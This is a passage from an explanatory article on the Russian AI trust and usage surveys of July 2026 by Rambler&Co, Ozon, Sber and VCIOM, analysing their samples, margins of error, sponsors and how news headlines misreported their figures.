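# How far Russians trust AI and how willing they are to use it: the surveys of July 2026

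## The July 2026 surveys and the terms needed to read them

Surveys about artificial intelligence ask people whether they trust the technology, what they would use it for and which decisions they would rather keep in human hands. Pollsters run them, and so do companies that build AI or depend on it. Five such surveys came out in Russia between 14 and 30 July 2026:

- On 14 July the media group Rambler&Co reported that 40% of the internet users it had asked were ready to turn to AI assistants for advice and plain explanations, which became "almost half" of Russians in РИА Новости's *Исследование* (2026), a story by the state news agency RIA Novosti.
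- On 15 July the online marketplace Ozon reported that 61% of 1,500 people trusted AI fully or for the most part, according to РИА Новости's *Опрос показал, насколько россияне доверяют ИИ* (2026).
- On 24 July the bank Sber released a tracking study (the same questions repeated over the years, here from 2019 to 2025) in which more than 80% supported the further development of AI, according to В городе N's *Лаборатория нейронаук Сбера* (2026).
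- On 27 July came ВЦИОМ's *Этика искусственного интеллекта* ("The ethics of artificial intelligence"), in which the state pollster, VCIOM in Latin letters, found that 67% wanted AI in some areas of life only.
- On 30 July VCIOM followed with a poll on use, ВЦИОМ's *Нейросети в нашей жизни* ("Neural networks in our life"), which put the share of internet users who had turned to AI in the past year at 78%.

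### Who asked

Rambler&Co runs websites and surveyed their visitors. The bank Sber bought the company outright in 2020. Sber sells AI, so its ownership would matter when interpreting the survey, but РИА Новости did not say who owned Rambler&Co in July 2026.

Ozon is a publicly traded company, and the conglomerate Sistema was its largest shareholder for years. It sells goods rather than chatbots, but it also develops generative AI. Andrei Dyadyunov, who commented on the survey for RIA Novosti, heads that work.

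The state owns just over half of Sber, Russia's largest bank. Sber has the most direct interest of all, because it makes GigaChat, one of the two best-known Russian chatbots. Its laboratory of neuroscience and human behaviour ran the tracking study.

VCIOM, the Russian Public Opinion Research Center, was founded in 1987 and has been wholly state-owned since 2003. It sells research and has no chatbot to promote, but its owner has an interest in AI. The state controls Sber and was writing rules for AI in July 2026. РИА Новости's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян считают необходимым маркировать ИИ-контент* (2026) covered the ethics poll alongside the news that President Putin had just signed a law regulating the technology.

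None of this is evidence that anyone manipulated the figures. A sponsor can usually influence the choice of questions and headline number more easily than the counting.

### The services behind the word "AI"

Russians commonly call a chatbot or an image generator a *neiroset* ("neural network"), and pollsters use the same word. The most popular is Alice AI, from the search company Yandex, which also makes the older voice assistant Alice. GigaChat is the other big domestic service. Andrei Daudrikh, VCIOM's director of social research, told Российская газета's *АЦ ВЦИОМ* (2026) that users associate GigaChat with expert work and hard problems, and Alice AI with everyday questions.

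OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have long excluded Russia from the countries they serve, so a Russian who wants ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude generally needs a VPN (software that disguises where the user is) or a reseller. The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek has been reachable without either. The mobile operator Beeline's figures for the first quarter of 2026 are consistent with this difference in access. Alice AI had a 67% share, DeepSeek 29% and ChatGPT 7%, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026). The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use several services. ChatGPT's share is probably too low, since an operator cannot normally see which site a customer opens through a VPN.

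People also use different services for different things. According to РИА Новости's *Опрос показал, сколько россиян использовали нейросети за последний год* (2026), respondents in VCIOM's July poll on use mostly turned to Alice AI to look things up (71%) and to get advice on everyday matters (46%). The leading tasks for DeepSeek were writing and editing texts (43%), explaining hard topics (42%) and handling data and reports (41%). So when a pollster asks about "AI" without naming a product, one respondent may be thinking of a tool for looking things up and another of a tool that drafts reports at work.

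### Three meanings of "trust"

Headline writers tend to file three different findings under trust in AI.

General trust is how much people say they trust AI when the question names no task or product. Ozon measured this on a scale from full trust to distrust, with a neutral midpoint.

Stated willingness is what people say they would use AI for. Rambler&Co asked its visitors about this with a list of everyday tasks. Their answers describe intentions, and a person can be willing to try something for years without doing it.

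Conditional acceptance is the view that AI belongs only in some areas, or that it may help as long as a person makes the final decision. The clearest July example is VCIOM's ethics poll, in which 82% said that AI should only suggest options and leave the decision to a human. In Rambler&Co's survey, reported in CNews' *Исследование Rambler&Co* (2026), 39% had no firm objection to AI on any topic, provided they kept control and could check the result. In the autumn, CNews' *80% россиян считают, что ИИ должен советовать человеку, а не решать* (2026) reported that eight in ten wanted AI to advise people on important matters such as medicine and finance, not to decide for them.

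Irina is an invented respondent, a 48-year-old bookkeeper in Tula who asks Alice AI about recipes and tax deadlines and rarely gets a bad answer. Ozon asks whether she trusts AI, and she says yes, on the whole. Rambler&Co asks whether she would go to an AI assistant for advice or to have something complicated explained, and she says yes again. Then VCIOM phones and asks where AI should be used. She is thinking of her mother's heart operation and says "Only in some areas". Her answers are consistent, but they count towards three different stories: that Russians trust AI, that they are ready to use it, and that they want it kept within limits.

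Many Russians must both trust AI and want a human to decide. If 61% of a population trust AI and 82% want a human to decide, at least 61 + 82 − 100 = 43% must hold both views. The 43% is only a rough guide because Ozon and VCIOM surveyed different populations (Ozon stopped at age 55). But even if both figures were ten points too high, the overlap would be at least 23%.

### The base: a percentage of whom?

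The base of a percentage is the group it is a share of, such as all adults, internet users, or people who already use AI. VCIOM's poll on AI use describes internet users, who are a large group in Russia. *Интернет стал нормой жизни россиян* (2026), an analysis of official statistics by ИСИЭЗ НИУ ВШЭ, an institute of Moscow's Higher School of Economics, reports that 92% of households had an internet connection in 2025. But a connected household can include people who never go online, and they presumably do not use chatbots, so the share of internet users who use AI is higher than the share of all adults who do.

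The base can also change within one press release. VCIOM reported that 78% of internet users had used a neural network in the past year and that 58% did so at least once a week. РИА Новости gave the 58% as a share of "respondents", alongside 23% who use AI one to three times a month and 13% who use it less often. Those three figures add up to 94%, so they can't be shares of all internet users if only 78% used AI at all. The 58% must be a share of AI users, as the summary on VCIOM's page indicates, which makes it about 45% of internet users (0.58 × 0.78). Российская газета made a worse error with the same sentence, printing 51%, VCIOM's earlier figure for weekly use, as the share who use AI more than once a week.

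Headlines sometimes omit both the survey question and the base. VCIOM asked internet users whether the development of AI would bring them personally more benefit or more harm over the next three to five years, and 64% expected more benefit. Карпенко (2026) reported this on the Vesti news site under the headline *Большая часть населения России поддерживает развитие ИИ* ("Most of Russia's population supports the development of AI"). Expecting to benefit from AI is not quite the same as supporting its development, and the result covers only internet users.

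Sber surveyed people aged 18 to 55 in cities of more than 100,000 who actively used smartphones and the internet and did not work in IT. *Отношение к ИИ. Более 80% россиян поддерживают его развитие* (Нечаев, 2026), published by the national weekly *Argumenty i Fakty*, also calls its respondents simply "Russians", although the sample excluded villagers, small-town residents and everyone over 55.

### Samples, weights and the margin of error

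In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of being selected. Telephone pollsters usually approximate this by dialing random numbers, as VCIOM does. In an opt-in survey, such as Rambler&Co's, a website shows a questionnaire and visitors choose whether to answer it.

| Published | Organiser | Dates of questioning | Who answered | How the organiser reached them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
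| 14 July | Rambler&Co | 3–13 July 2026 | over 2,000 internet users | on its own websites |
| 15 July | Ozon | no dates given | 1,500 people aged 18–55 | no method given |
| 24 July | Sber | 2019, 2022 and 2025 | about 1,000 city residents aged 18–55 each time | no method given |
| 27 July | VCIOM (ethics) | 3 July 2026 | 1,600 adults | by telephone |
| 30 July | VCIOM (use) | 25–27 June 2026 | 3,209 adults | online |

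Whatever the method, the people who answer rarely match the population, and pollsters correct for this by weighting: they count some answers for more and others for less. Suppose a survey of 1,000 people contains 700 under the age of 40, in a country where the under-40s are half of all adults. Suppose also that 70% of the younger group trust AI and 40% of the older group. The raw result is 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 40 = 61%. The pollster then gives each younger respondent a weight of 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, and each older one 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67. Both groups now count for half, and the result falls to 55%. (These numbers are invented; that the raw figure equals Ozon's only shows how much an uncorrected age mix could matter.)

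Even a perfectly drawn sample will miss the true figure by a little, because chance decides who is in it. The margin of error measures that chance variation. For a share *p* among *n* people drawn at random it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

The square root is the standard deviation of the result over many imagined repetitions of the draw, and multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin that covers 95% of those results. For 61% of 1,500 people, p(1−p) is 0.61 × 0.39 = 0.2379. Dividing by 1,500 gives about 0.000159, whose square root is 0.0126. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0247, or about 2.5 percentage points. If Ozon had drawn its respondents at random, the plausible range would run from 58.5% to 63.5%.

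The margin of error shrinks with the square root of *n*, so a pollster has to question four times as many people to halve it. Subgroups have wider margins because they contain fewer people. РИА Новости reported that full trust was highest among people aged 18 to 24, but didn't say how many of the 1,500 respondents were in that group. If 150 were, the margin on a share near 50% would be 8 points. Weighting also reduces precision. In the invented survey above, it widens the margin from about 3.1 points to 3.4.

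The formula gives the largest margin of error at p = 50%, and pollsters normally quote that maximum. VCIOM's stated margins match it. For the telephone poll of 1,600 people, the formula gives 2.45 points, and VCIOM stated a maximum of 2.5. For the online poll of 3,209 people, it gives 1.73, and VCIOM stated 1.7. The online margin is valid if VCIOM selected respondents by some random procedure, but it means much less if they volunteered.

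The margin-of-error formula doesn't apply to an opt-in survey, because it describes how results vary between random samples, and people choose for themselves whether to answer an opt-in survey. The likely error comes from who chooses to answer. Suppose 44% of a population trust AI, and they are twice as likely as the rest to answer a questionnaire about it. The share of respondents who trust AI will then be (2 × 44)/(2 × 44 + 56), or about 61%. It will be about 61% whether 1,500 people answer or 1.5 million, while the margin calculated from the formula shrinks around the wrong number. Weighting by age and sex does not correct this if, within each group, people who trust AI are still more likely to answer.

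Random dialling has its own version of the problem, since many people hang up, and those who stay on the line may differ from those who don't. The difference between the methods is one of degree, but it can be large, as two Ukrainian surveys from early 2026 suggest. In January interviewers phoned a random sample of mobile numbers and reached 1,003 people, and Babel's *Survey* reported that over 60% of Ukrainians did not use AI. In March the research company Gradus, which questions people through a mobile app, found the opposite and reported it in *85% of Ukrainians use AI, but only 6% pay for it*. Gradus counted occasional users, and differences in wording may account for part of the gap. But two months of growth cannot plausibly explain a jump from under 40% to 85%, and people who answer surveys in an app are already comfortable using their phones.

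## Company polls: the Rambler and Ozon surveys

Most of the July headlines drew on two numbers, one from Rambler&Co and one from Ozon. Rambler&Co's 40%, which was reported as "almost half", is the share of respondents who picked one use of AI ahead of five others. Ozon asked directly about trust in AI, and 61% said they trust it, but the survey covered only people aged 18 to 55.

### What Rambler&Co's visitors answered

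Men made up 51% of the visitors who filled in Rambler&Co's questionnaire. РИА Новости gave the answers to two questions, which appear here in paraphrase:

| Question | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| What would you use an AI assistant for? | Advice, and simple explanations of complicated topics | 40% |
| | A universal tool for all sorts of everyday situations | 18% |
| | Learning: study, languages, new skills | 16% |
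| | Planning the day, to-do lists, reminders | 14% |
| | Shopping and household tasks | 6% |
| | Evening entertainment, leisure, travel | 6% |
| How do you see AI assistants? | A good tool, but not a solution to every problem | 44% |
| | I hope people won't gradually lose the ability to manage on their own | 26% |
| | Positively, mainly because they save time and effort on routine | 19% |
| | I haven't found much real use for them yet | 11% |

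Each set of answers adds up to exactly 100%, so respondents seem to have picked one answer per question. If they could have ticked several uses, the total would almost certainly have been well above 100%. (The five leading uses in Ozon's survey add up to about 200%.)

None of the six reported answers is a refusal to use AI. Perhaps Rambler&Co had a "none of these" option and left it out when calculating the shares, but more likely it never offered one. The company's release, carried by CNews, says the question asked in which everyday tasks people were "already ready" to use AI assistants. That wording leaves no accurate answer for someone who isn't ready to use them for anything. The 39% who had no firm objection on any topic come from a separate question about which decisions people would rather not hand over.

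This kind of question ranks uses but can't show how many people are willing to use AI for each one. For example, everyone in one group of 100 people might be willing to use AI for every task on the list, while each person in another group of 100 would use it only for their favourite task. If both groups had the same favourites, their results would be the same, with 40% choosing advice. But all 100 people in the first group would ask AI for advice, compared with only 40 in the second.

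Even as a ranking, the table covers first choices only. Shopping could be the second choice of nearly everyone and still get 6%.

### "Almost half" and "89%"

RIA Novosti's story uses "almost half" in its headline, in the AI-written summary beneath it and in its first sentence. The 40% figure appears only further down, in a quotation from the release. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference. For a random sample of 2,000, the margin of error on 40% would be 2.1 points, which puts the top of the range at about 42%.

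The same first sentence also wrongly presents a stated intention as behaviour. It gives 16% as the share of people using AI for study and languages, but in the release 16% "see benefit" in it for those purposes.

The headline figure of 40% may understate how many respondents would ask AI for advice. The 18% who chose "a universal tool" presumably would too, which brings the total to 58%. Some respondents may have picked advice only because they had no way to refuse. The 11% who had found little use for AI are the most likely to have done so. If all of them chose advice or the universal tool without meaning it, 58 − 11 = 47% would remain. Many of those who chose learning or planning would probably ask for advice as well. So it's a fair guess that more than half of the respondents would ask an AI assistant for advice, although the survey didn't measure this and the 40% is not evidence for it.

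Rambler&Co used a different number in the title of its own release, which CNews carried on 14 July: "89% of Russians have positive experience of interacting with neural networks in everyday life". The only obvious way to get 89% from the published answers is to add the percentages for every answer to the second question except the last (44 + 26 + 19).

This is a worse headline than "almost half". The 26% hoped that people will not lose their independence, which sounds more like a worry than a good experience, though the full wording of that answer may have been warmer than the summary. Without them, the total falls from 89% to 63%. The answer that a tool is good but no cure-all is favourable, but a person can hold that opinion without having used the tool. The list also lacked a clearly hostile answer. Respondents who think chatbots are harmful had to choose between having found little use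 for them and hoping that people keep their independence, and the second choice would have counted them among the 89%.

Both headlines also omit that the respondents were visitors to one company's websites. The near-even split between men and women does little to correct for this. Women are about 54% of Russia's population, so men are slightly over-represented, but if men and women differed by 10 points on some answer, correcting a 5-point imbalance would move the total by only half a point. Age and education could matter much more, but RIA Novosti didn't report either. It also mentioned no weighting, and it published its story at 2:21 a.m. the day after questioning ended, which left little time for any.

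### What Ozon's respondents answered

Ozon asked directly about trust. According to РИА Новости, 49% tended to trust AI and 12% trusted it fully, a total of 61%. 29% were neutral, 8% tended to distrust it, and the remaining 2% or so distrusted it outright.

The total combines two answers, which is reasonable because both groups said they trusted AI. But four-fifths of the 61% chose the milder answer. People can easily trust AI in this way and still want it in only some areas of life, as VCIOM found 67% did.

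The headline writers also rounded Ozon's 61%. RIA Novosti wrote "more than 50%", while Ozon's own release of 15 July, in CNews' *Ozon* (2026), had "more than 60%". Within two days, RIA Novosti had rounded Rambler&Co's 40% up to almost half and Ozon's 61% down to more than half. A reader of both stories could easily conclude that the two surveys had similar results.

Ozon's 61% trust figure can't be compared with one from a poll that offers only "trust" and "distrust", because 29% of Ozon's respondents chose a neutral option. Without that option, they would have had to take sides or skip the question. If they had split in the same proportion as everyone else, trust would have been 61/(61 + 10), or 86%.

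Ozon found that full trust was most common at ages 18 to 24 and outright distrust among people over 45, but it gave no percentages for either group. The finding about distrust rests on only 2% of the 1,500 respondents, or 30 people across all age groups. The finding about full trust is more reliable because it rests on 12%, or 180 people. Neither finding shows how the 49% who "rather trust" AI divide by age, although they are most of those who trust AI.

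Respondents could name several uses, and the most common were making texts, images and videos (52%), translating (50%) and looking for goods (45%). A third came across AI in maps and navigation, and a fifth in games and entertainment apps. Women were more likely to make content with AI, and men to translate with it. Most people have come to trust route planners over many years, so some of the 61% may have been thinking of one, rather than a chatbot, when they answered the trust question.

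Dyadyunov, Ozon's head of generative AI, told RIA Novosti that as trust grows, digital literacy matters just as much, and that people should treat any recommendation as help in making a decision, not as unconditional truth.

A week later Ozon released more answers, again from 1,500 people aged 18 to 55 and probably from the same survey. Sostav.ru's *37% россиян считают, что ИИ делает онлайн-покупки безопаснее* (2026) ("37% of Russians think AI makes online shopping safer") reported that it made no difference to 61% when an online service gave them an answer written by AI. This figure is separate from the 61% who trust AI. But 22% trusted information less once they learned AI had produced it, and 17% trusted it more than advice from people or their own searching. If these are the same respondents, most people who say they trust AI do not prefer its answers to a human's.

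The answers about personal data are another reason not to infer trust from use, because 16% were wary of AI services analysing what they do online but kept using them. Another 59% were not worried because they believed their data was well protected, and 7% were completely opposed.

### Adults over 55

Ozon's 61% leaves out people over 55. How low would trust in that group have to be for the share among all adults to fall below half?

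Going by the population estimates of Rosstat, the state statistics service, people over 55 are a little more than a third of Russia's adults, roughly 37%. Suppose Ozon's figure is exactly right for the other 63%, and call the share of older people who trust AI *x*. Trust among all adults is then

0.63 × 61 + 0.37 × *x*

The first term is 38.4, so the total reaches 50 when *x* = (50 − 38.4)/0.37, or about 31%. If fewer than 31% of people over 55 trust AI, those who trust it are not a majority overall.

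The threshold isn't very sensitive to the share of adults over 55. It is about 28% if that share is a third and about 34% if it is 40%. It is more sensitive to Ozon's trust figure. If true trust among the under-56s is 55%, because respondents were keener on AI than the rest, the threshold rises to about 41%.

A 30-point gap between younger and older people is large but plausible. It would not require older people to be hostile to AI, because the scale had a neutral option, which people who have never used a chatbot may well choose. If 30% of the over-55s trusted AI, 50% were neutral and 20% distrusted it, more of them would trust AI than distrust it, and the national figure would still be just under half. Ozon's age pattern suggests such a gap, but without percentages it can't show whether the gap is this large.

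If Ozon's figure of 61% is right for Russians aged 18 to 55, it guarantees only that at least 38% of all adults trust AI, because the survey didn't include older people. "Most Russians aged 18 to 55 trust AI, mostly with reservations" is a reasonable summary if Ozon's respondents resembled other people their age. "Most Russians trust AI" may also be true, but supporting it would require evidence from people over 55.

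### The sponsors' interest

Ozon had a commercial interest in the findings. On 4 August, 20 days after the trust figure came out, it began testing its own AI assistant for choosing goods, as Dexter reported on the technology site iXBT in *Ozon запускает ИИ, который поможет выбрать покупку* (2026). In October Российская газета interviewed Dyadyunov under a headline about neural networks raising sales on online marketplaces. News that Russians trust AI, and that nearly half of them already use it to find goods, helps a company with such a product. Dyadyunov's caution helps too, since a shopping assistant will sometimes recommend the wrong thing.

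Rambler&Co's interest is less direct. It was still working with Sber in November 2025, when the two published a joint poll ahead of AI Journey, an AI conference. According to CNews, Rambler&Co reported in September 2026 that 56% of Russians would give up a neural network that didn't understand Russian culture and mentality. That result most suits makers of Russian chatbots, such as Sber. Few companies would ask the question unless they wanted to compare domestic services with foreign ones.

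But both companies also publish results that do AI no favours. Ozon's headline in October, in CNews' *Ozon* (2026), was that a third of Russians use AI every day but "only 11%" are ready to trust it fully. In November it announced that 70% thought AI had made it harder to recognise what fraudsters are doing, as reported in CNews' *Ozon* (2026). In July, by contrast, CNews' *Ozon* (2026) had carried the company's finding that 48% thought AI made online shopping safer. (The two findings can both be true, since a shop's filters may improve while scam calls become more convincing.)

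Rambler&Co has a similar record. According to CNews, it reported in August, in a study with the youth award ШУМ, that the general public was accepting the spread of AI more slowly than journalists were. TASS's *One in four Russians use AI in daily life* reported that a joint poll by Rambler&Co and Sber found that only one in four respondents used AI in daily life even occasionally. Sber makes chatbots, and it would not have led with that result if it were trying to show that everyone uses them.

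The simplest explanation for this mixture is that companies publish polls to get their names into the news. That gives them a reason to publish any striking figure, such as "89%" or "only 11%", whether it is alarming or flattering.

The sponsors' interest probably matters more for Rambler&Co's result than for Ozon's. Rambler&Co apparently gave respondents no way to refuse, and it reached its headline figure by adding an answer expressing a worry to two favourable ones. Ozon used a balanced scale with two positive answers, two negative ones and a midpoint. The midpoint makes a high figure less likely, and a company determined to get one could have left it out. Ozon's age limit does favour a high figure, but Sber used the same limit for its tracking study, so it may just be common practice in market research.

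Ozon does not say how it found its respondents, and this may matter more than its interest in the result. If they were customers answering in its app, that alone could easily have raised it by several points without anyone intending this.

### Group differences and rankings

A biased sample can still give a good estimate of the difference between two groups if the bias is about equal in both. Suppose 50% of younger people and 35% of older people trust AI, and in both groups those who trust it are twice as likely to answer the survey as those who don't. The survey will show 100/150, or 67%, for the younger group and 70/135, or 52%, for the older. Both figures are about 17 points too high, but the difference is still about 15 points.

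The bias probably differs by age, because pensioners who fill in questionnaires on websites are more unusual for their age than students who do. If older people who trust AI were four times as likely to answer as those who don't, measured trust in the older group would be 140/205, or 68%, slightly higher than in the younger group. Online surveys therefore probably understate the age gap. Ozon still found that full trust was more common among the young, which makes it more likely that the gap is real.

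Differences between men and women are safer to interpret, because there is less reason to expect self-selection to differ by sex. In Ozon's release of 22 July, 63% of women and 55% of men expected AI to become a much more noticeable part of everyday life within three to five years. In a random sample with about 750 people of each sex, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points. The 8-point difference is therefore probably not noise, though it concerns expectations rather than trust.

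Rankings can also be accurate when the sample is biased, but they depend heavily on which answers the survey offers. Advice and explanations, the most popular use in Rambler&Co's survey, is missing from Ozon's top five, while content and translation, which lead in Ozon's survey, are missing from Rambler&Co's six. Ozon probably didn't offer advice and explanations as an option, since it is hard to believe that fewer than a fifth of its respondents had ever asked AI to explain something.

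Shopping is the one use that both surveys covered. In Ozon's survey, 45% of respondents had looked for goods with AI, while in Rambler&Co's, 6% considered this the most natural use. Most of the gap could come from the format alone, since Ozon's respondents could tick everything they did and Rambler&Co's had to pick one thing. Both figures could therefore be true of the same group. Part of the gap may also come from Ozon's sample, if it consisted of the company's customers.

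Ozon could learn more from its trust question by asking it again in the same way, since a steady bias also largely cancels out of a trend. Its October survey did not do this. The "only 11%" ready to trust AI fully had chosen a different answer from July's 12%. According to RT's *Исследование* (2026), they were prepared to use AI fully in any area of life, including health, money and family. Someone who trusts AI completely as a translator might not choose that answer.

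## National polls repeated over several years

To find out whether Russians trust AI more than they used to, pollsters have to ask comparable groups the same questions again. Three survey projects have done this. VCIOM repeated questions on AI and ethics from 2023 in July 2026. Sber surveyed residents of large cities in 2019, 2022 and 2025. The research company ROMIR and the School of Communications at Moscow's Higher School of Economics (HSE) re-interviewed most of the people they had interviewed in 2024.

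Their published results don't include a general question about trust in AI that was asked more than once, but they do include related questions about where AI should be used, whether people would rather deal with a human, and whether technology worries them.

| Organiser | What respondents said | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCIOM | AI belongs in some areas of life only | 67% (2023) | 67% (2026) |
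| | AI belongs everywhere | 18% (2023) | 19% (2026) |
| | AI belongs nowhere | 11% (2023) | 9% (2026) |
| | AI products need a label | 69% (2023) | 77% (2026) |
| Sber | I prefer a person to a chatbot | 61% (2019) | 69% (2025) |
| | My skills are vulnerable to automation (ages 18–30) | 47% (2019) | 39% (2025) |
| ROMIR and HSE | The spread of technology doesn't worry me | 39.5% (2024) | 42.6% (second wave) |
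| | I use AI | 27.3% (2024) | 39.2% (second wave) |

### VCIOM on where AI belongs

VCIOM asked its ethics questions in Sputnik, its regular telephone poll. It weights the answers by each person's chance of selection and by characteristics such as age and sex. Unlike Ozon and Sber, VCIOM reached people over 55, which makes its poll the best of the July surveys for describing the whole adult population. Its main weakness is that interviewers made all the calls in one day, which left little time to ring back people who were busy or out.

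Respondents could say that AI belongs in all possible areas of life, only in some, or in none. VCIOM described the answers as stable since 2023, which is fair. When a pollster compares two independent samples, chance affects both of them, and the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂)

If VCIOM interviewed 1,600 people in 2023, as it did in 2026, the change in the share who want AI nowhere has a standard error of √((0.11 × 0.89 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 1,600) ≈ 0.0106, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.1 points. The fall from 11% to 9% is almost as large as that margin, so chance could only just account for it. The one-point rise in the share who want AI everywhere is well within its margin of 2.7 points.

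But the middle answer is so broad that acceptance could have widened considerably, or narrowed, without changing the 67%. Someone who in 2023 would have allowed AI only in route planners, and who now accepts it for translating contracts and reading X-rays, would say "only in some areas" both times.

In October 2024 VCIOM phoned 1,600 people and asked about trust in AI field by field. TASS reported trust at 19% each for the economy, the social sphere and military affairs, 18% for security and 13% for public administration. Asking that question again would show whether "some areas" now means more areas than it did then. The poll also suggests that few Russians hold an extreme view, since 8% saw good effects from AI in all three of the areas that VCIOM used to classify respondents, and another 8% saw bad effects in all three.

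Men are keener on AI than women are. In July 2026, 24% of men wanted it everywhere, compared with 19% of all respondents. Men are about 45% of Russian adults, so the figure for women must be about 15% (0.45 × 24 + 0.55 × 15 ≈ 19). The 9-point difference is far too large to be due to chance.

VCIOM also found that 27–29% of millennials, whom it defines as people born between 1982 and 2000, wanted AI used everywhere. Millennials are roughly a third of adults, so the share among everyone older and younger works out to about 14%. Ozon, by contrast, found full trust in AI most common at ages 18 to 24. The results are compatible, since a student may fully trust a chatbot with an essay and still not want one in a courtroom.

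### Labels, ethics and the final decision

The clearest change in VCIOM's poll is in support for labeling. The share of respondents who thought it necessary to label products, images and decisions made with AI rose from 69% in 2023 to 73% in 2024 and 77% in 2026. The total rise is 8 points, against a margin of error of about 3.

iXBT wrongly dated the 73% to 2025, which changes the shape of the trend. On iXBT's dates, demand for labels grew by 2 points a year and then by 4. On the correct dates it grew by 4 and then by 2. (Nobody should conclude from this that the rise is slowing, because differences that small are mostly noise.)

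People may want labels more without trusting AI less. AI-made text and video were far more common in 2026 than in 2023 and harder to recognise, so people may want labels to know what to check.

VCIOM also asked whether AI can make decisions that conform to ethical and moral norms. According to RIA Novosti, 6% thought it already can, 19% expected it to within five years, and 34% thought it never will (Российская газета printed 33%). The other two-fifths presumably expected it to take longer or had no opinion.

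Oleg Mavrin, an expert at VCIOM, told Российская газета that society understands the technology's current limits fairly accurately. In his view, neural networks have no internal standard for judging what is true and cannot take responsibility for the consequences of their decisions, so most people insist that a human have the final say wherever mistakes could have serious consequences. He expects this human role to become more important as AI spreads.

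Mavrin predicts that the demand for a human will last, but that depends on people's reasons, which the published answers don't include. Someone may want a surgeon to make the decision because AI gets things wrong, or because a patient can sue a surgeon. Better AI would weaken the first reason but not the second. The demand will probably last if most respondents were thinking of accountability, but it could fade quite quickly if they were thinking of errors.

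Mavrin also said that eight in ten do not believe algorithms can act ethically. This fits the poll only if the figure refers to AI today, because 25% think AI can already act ethically or will be able to within five years. That leaves at most 75% who think it won't be able to by then.

RIA Novosti reported that 82% want AI only to suggest options and didn't limit the figure to any kind of decision, while iXBT tied it to matters of human life and health. If iXBT is right, the result is much less surprising, and it is weak evidence about whether Russians want a person to approve a shopping list or a route.

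The joint poll by Sber and Rambler&Co in November 2026 produced almost the same number, with eight in ten wanting AI only to advise on important matters. Another 13% would leave simple tasks to it, and 2% would let it decide alone once someone had verified its reliability. If Rambler&Co again surveyed visitors to its websites, the view that a human should decide doesn't depend much on who answers.

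### What Sber's "more than 80%" means

Sber's headline figure measures support for the further development of AI, not trust. *Argumenty i Fakty* used "support" in its headline, but the page title, which search engines usually display, says that more than 80% of Russians consider AI useful. Someone can find a chatbot useful and still want its makers to slow down.

People can also find AI useful without trusting it. Anna Kartasheva, a researcher at HSE's ANR-Lab, has pointed to a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 72% called AI a useful tool but half did not trust its accuracy.

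Sber published no figure for 2019 or 2022 next to the 80%, so it can't show a rise in support either.

Sber's study centers on 14 pairs of opposite words, such as "transparent" and "foggy", or "controllable" and "uncontrollable". Each respondent marks where AI falls between the two words, and the researchers track the average mark from one wave to the next. This kind of scale, called a semantic differential in psychology, can show a change in AI's image well before people change their answers to a yes-or-no question.

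According to a Sber release printed by В городе N, most respondents in 2019 saw AI as an understandable and predictable algorithm, and thought mainly of voice assistants and driverless cars. Ratings on most of the positive qualities peaked in 2022. By 2025 people considered AI useful and progressive, but less transparent, less clearly defined and less controllable. The release doesn't include scores, so it's impossible to say how far the ratings fell.

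Transparency and control are close to what many people mean by trust, so this is evidence against a steady rise in trust. Sber nevertheless mentioned "growing trust in the technology" when explaining that few people would delegate medical decisions to AI. It gave no figure for this growth, and its own account of the 14 pairs suggests the opposite from 2022 on.

Sber attributes the 2022 peak to the arrival of generative AI, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until 30 November of that year. Unless Sber did its interviews in December, respondents knew generative AI mostly from image generators, and many had probably only read about them. Andrei Kurpatov, the laboratory's scientific director, describes the later change as a move from idealisation to a balanced understanding and a sign of a more mature digital culture. That may be right, though it is also the interpretation that best suits a company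 that sells AI. Respondents may instead have noticed that the AI of 2025 was harder to understand and control than the voice assistant of 2019.

The share who would choose a person over a chatbot rose from 61% to 69% between 2019 and 2025. With about 1,000 people in each wave, the margin of error on the difference would be around 4 points if Sber had drawn them at random. Sber used the same method each time, so much of any bias should cancel out. But heavy smartphone users were a more select group in 2019 than in 2025, so part of the rise could come from a change in who qualified for the survey.

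In 2019, a "chatbot" was usually the automated helpdesk of a bank or phone company. Many firms have since put such bots between customers and staff, so the 69% may reflect irritation with customer service as much as distrust of AI. It is still one of the more believable numbers in the release, since Sber runs such bots and gains little by reporting that people dislike them. It is also consistent with the November poll, in which Sber and Rambler&Co asked what would raise trust in neural networks. The most popular answer was being able to reach a live specialist at any moment (37%). Fewer chose explanations of the AI's answers (25%), published results of independent checks (24%) or openness from developers about how their models work (14%).

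Among people aged 18 to 30, the share who considered their skills vulnerable to automation fell from 47% to 39%. Sber didn't say how many people of that age it surveyed. If there were 300 in each wave, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 points, so chance could just about account for the whole fall. Young people were still more worried than older groups about their skills being automated.

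Opinions varied much more between industries than over time. In 2025, 63% did not object to AI in online shops, compared with 47% for mobile operators, 38% each for banks and state services, 35% for medicine and 22% for insurance. Within medicine, 16% approved of AI in diagnosis and 10% in surgery. Sber described a trend only for insurance, where acceptance fell in 2022 and had not recovered by 2025. People's general image of AI was at its best in 2022, which is a good reason not to infer acceptance of particular uses from enthusiasm for the technology.

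### Interviewing the same people twice

VCIOM phones a new random sample each time, so it can measure how a total has changed but not how many people changed their minds. The 67% it found in both years could mean that nobody changed their mind, or that a tenth of adults lost their reservations about AI while another tenth developed some. Telling these apart requires a panel study, which surveys the same people each time.

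ROMIR and HSE repeated their poll with most of the same people. In the first wave, HSE's School of Communications and ROMIR (2024) questioned 2,500 people online for *Информационные технологии в восприятии россиян* ("Information technologies as Russians perceive them"). The respondents were aged 18 to 65, belonged to ROMIR's standing panel and were fairly advanced users of technology. ROMIR's *Practice vs. Panic* summarises the second wave, which followed up 81.2% of them, or about 2,030 people.

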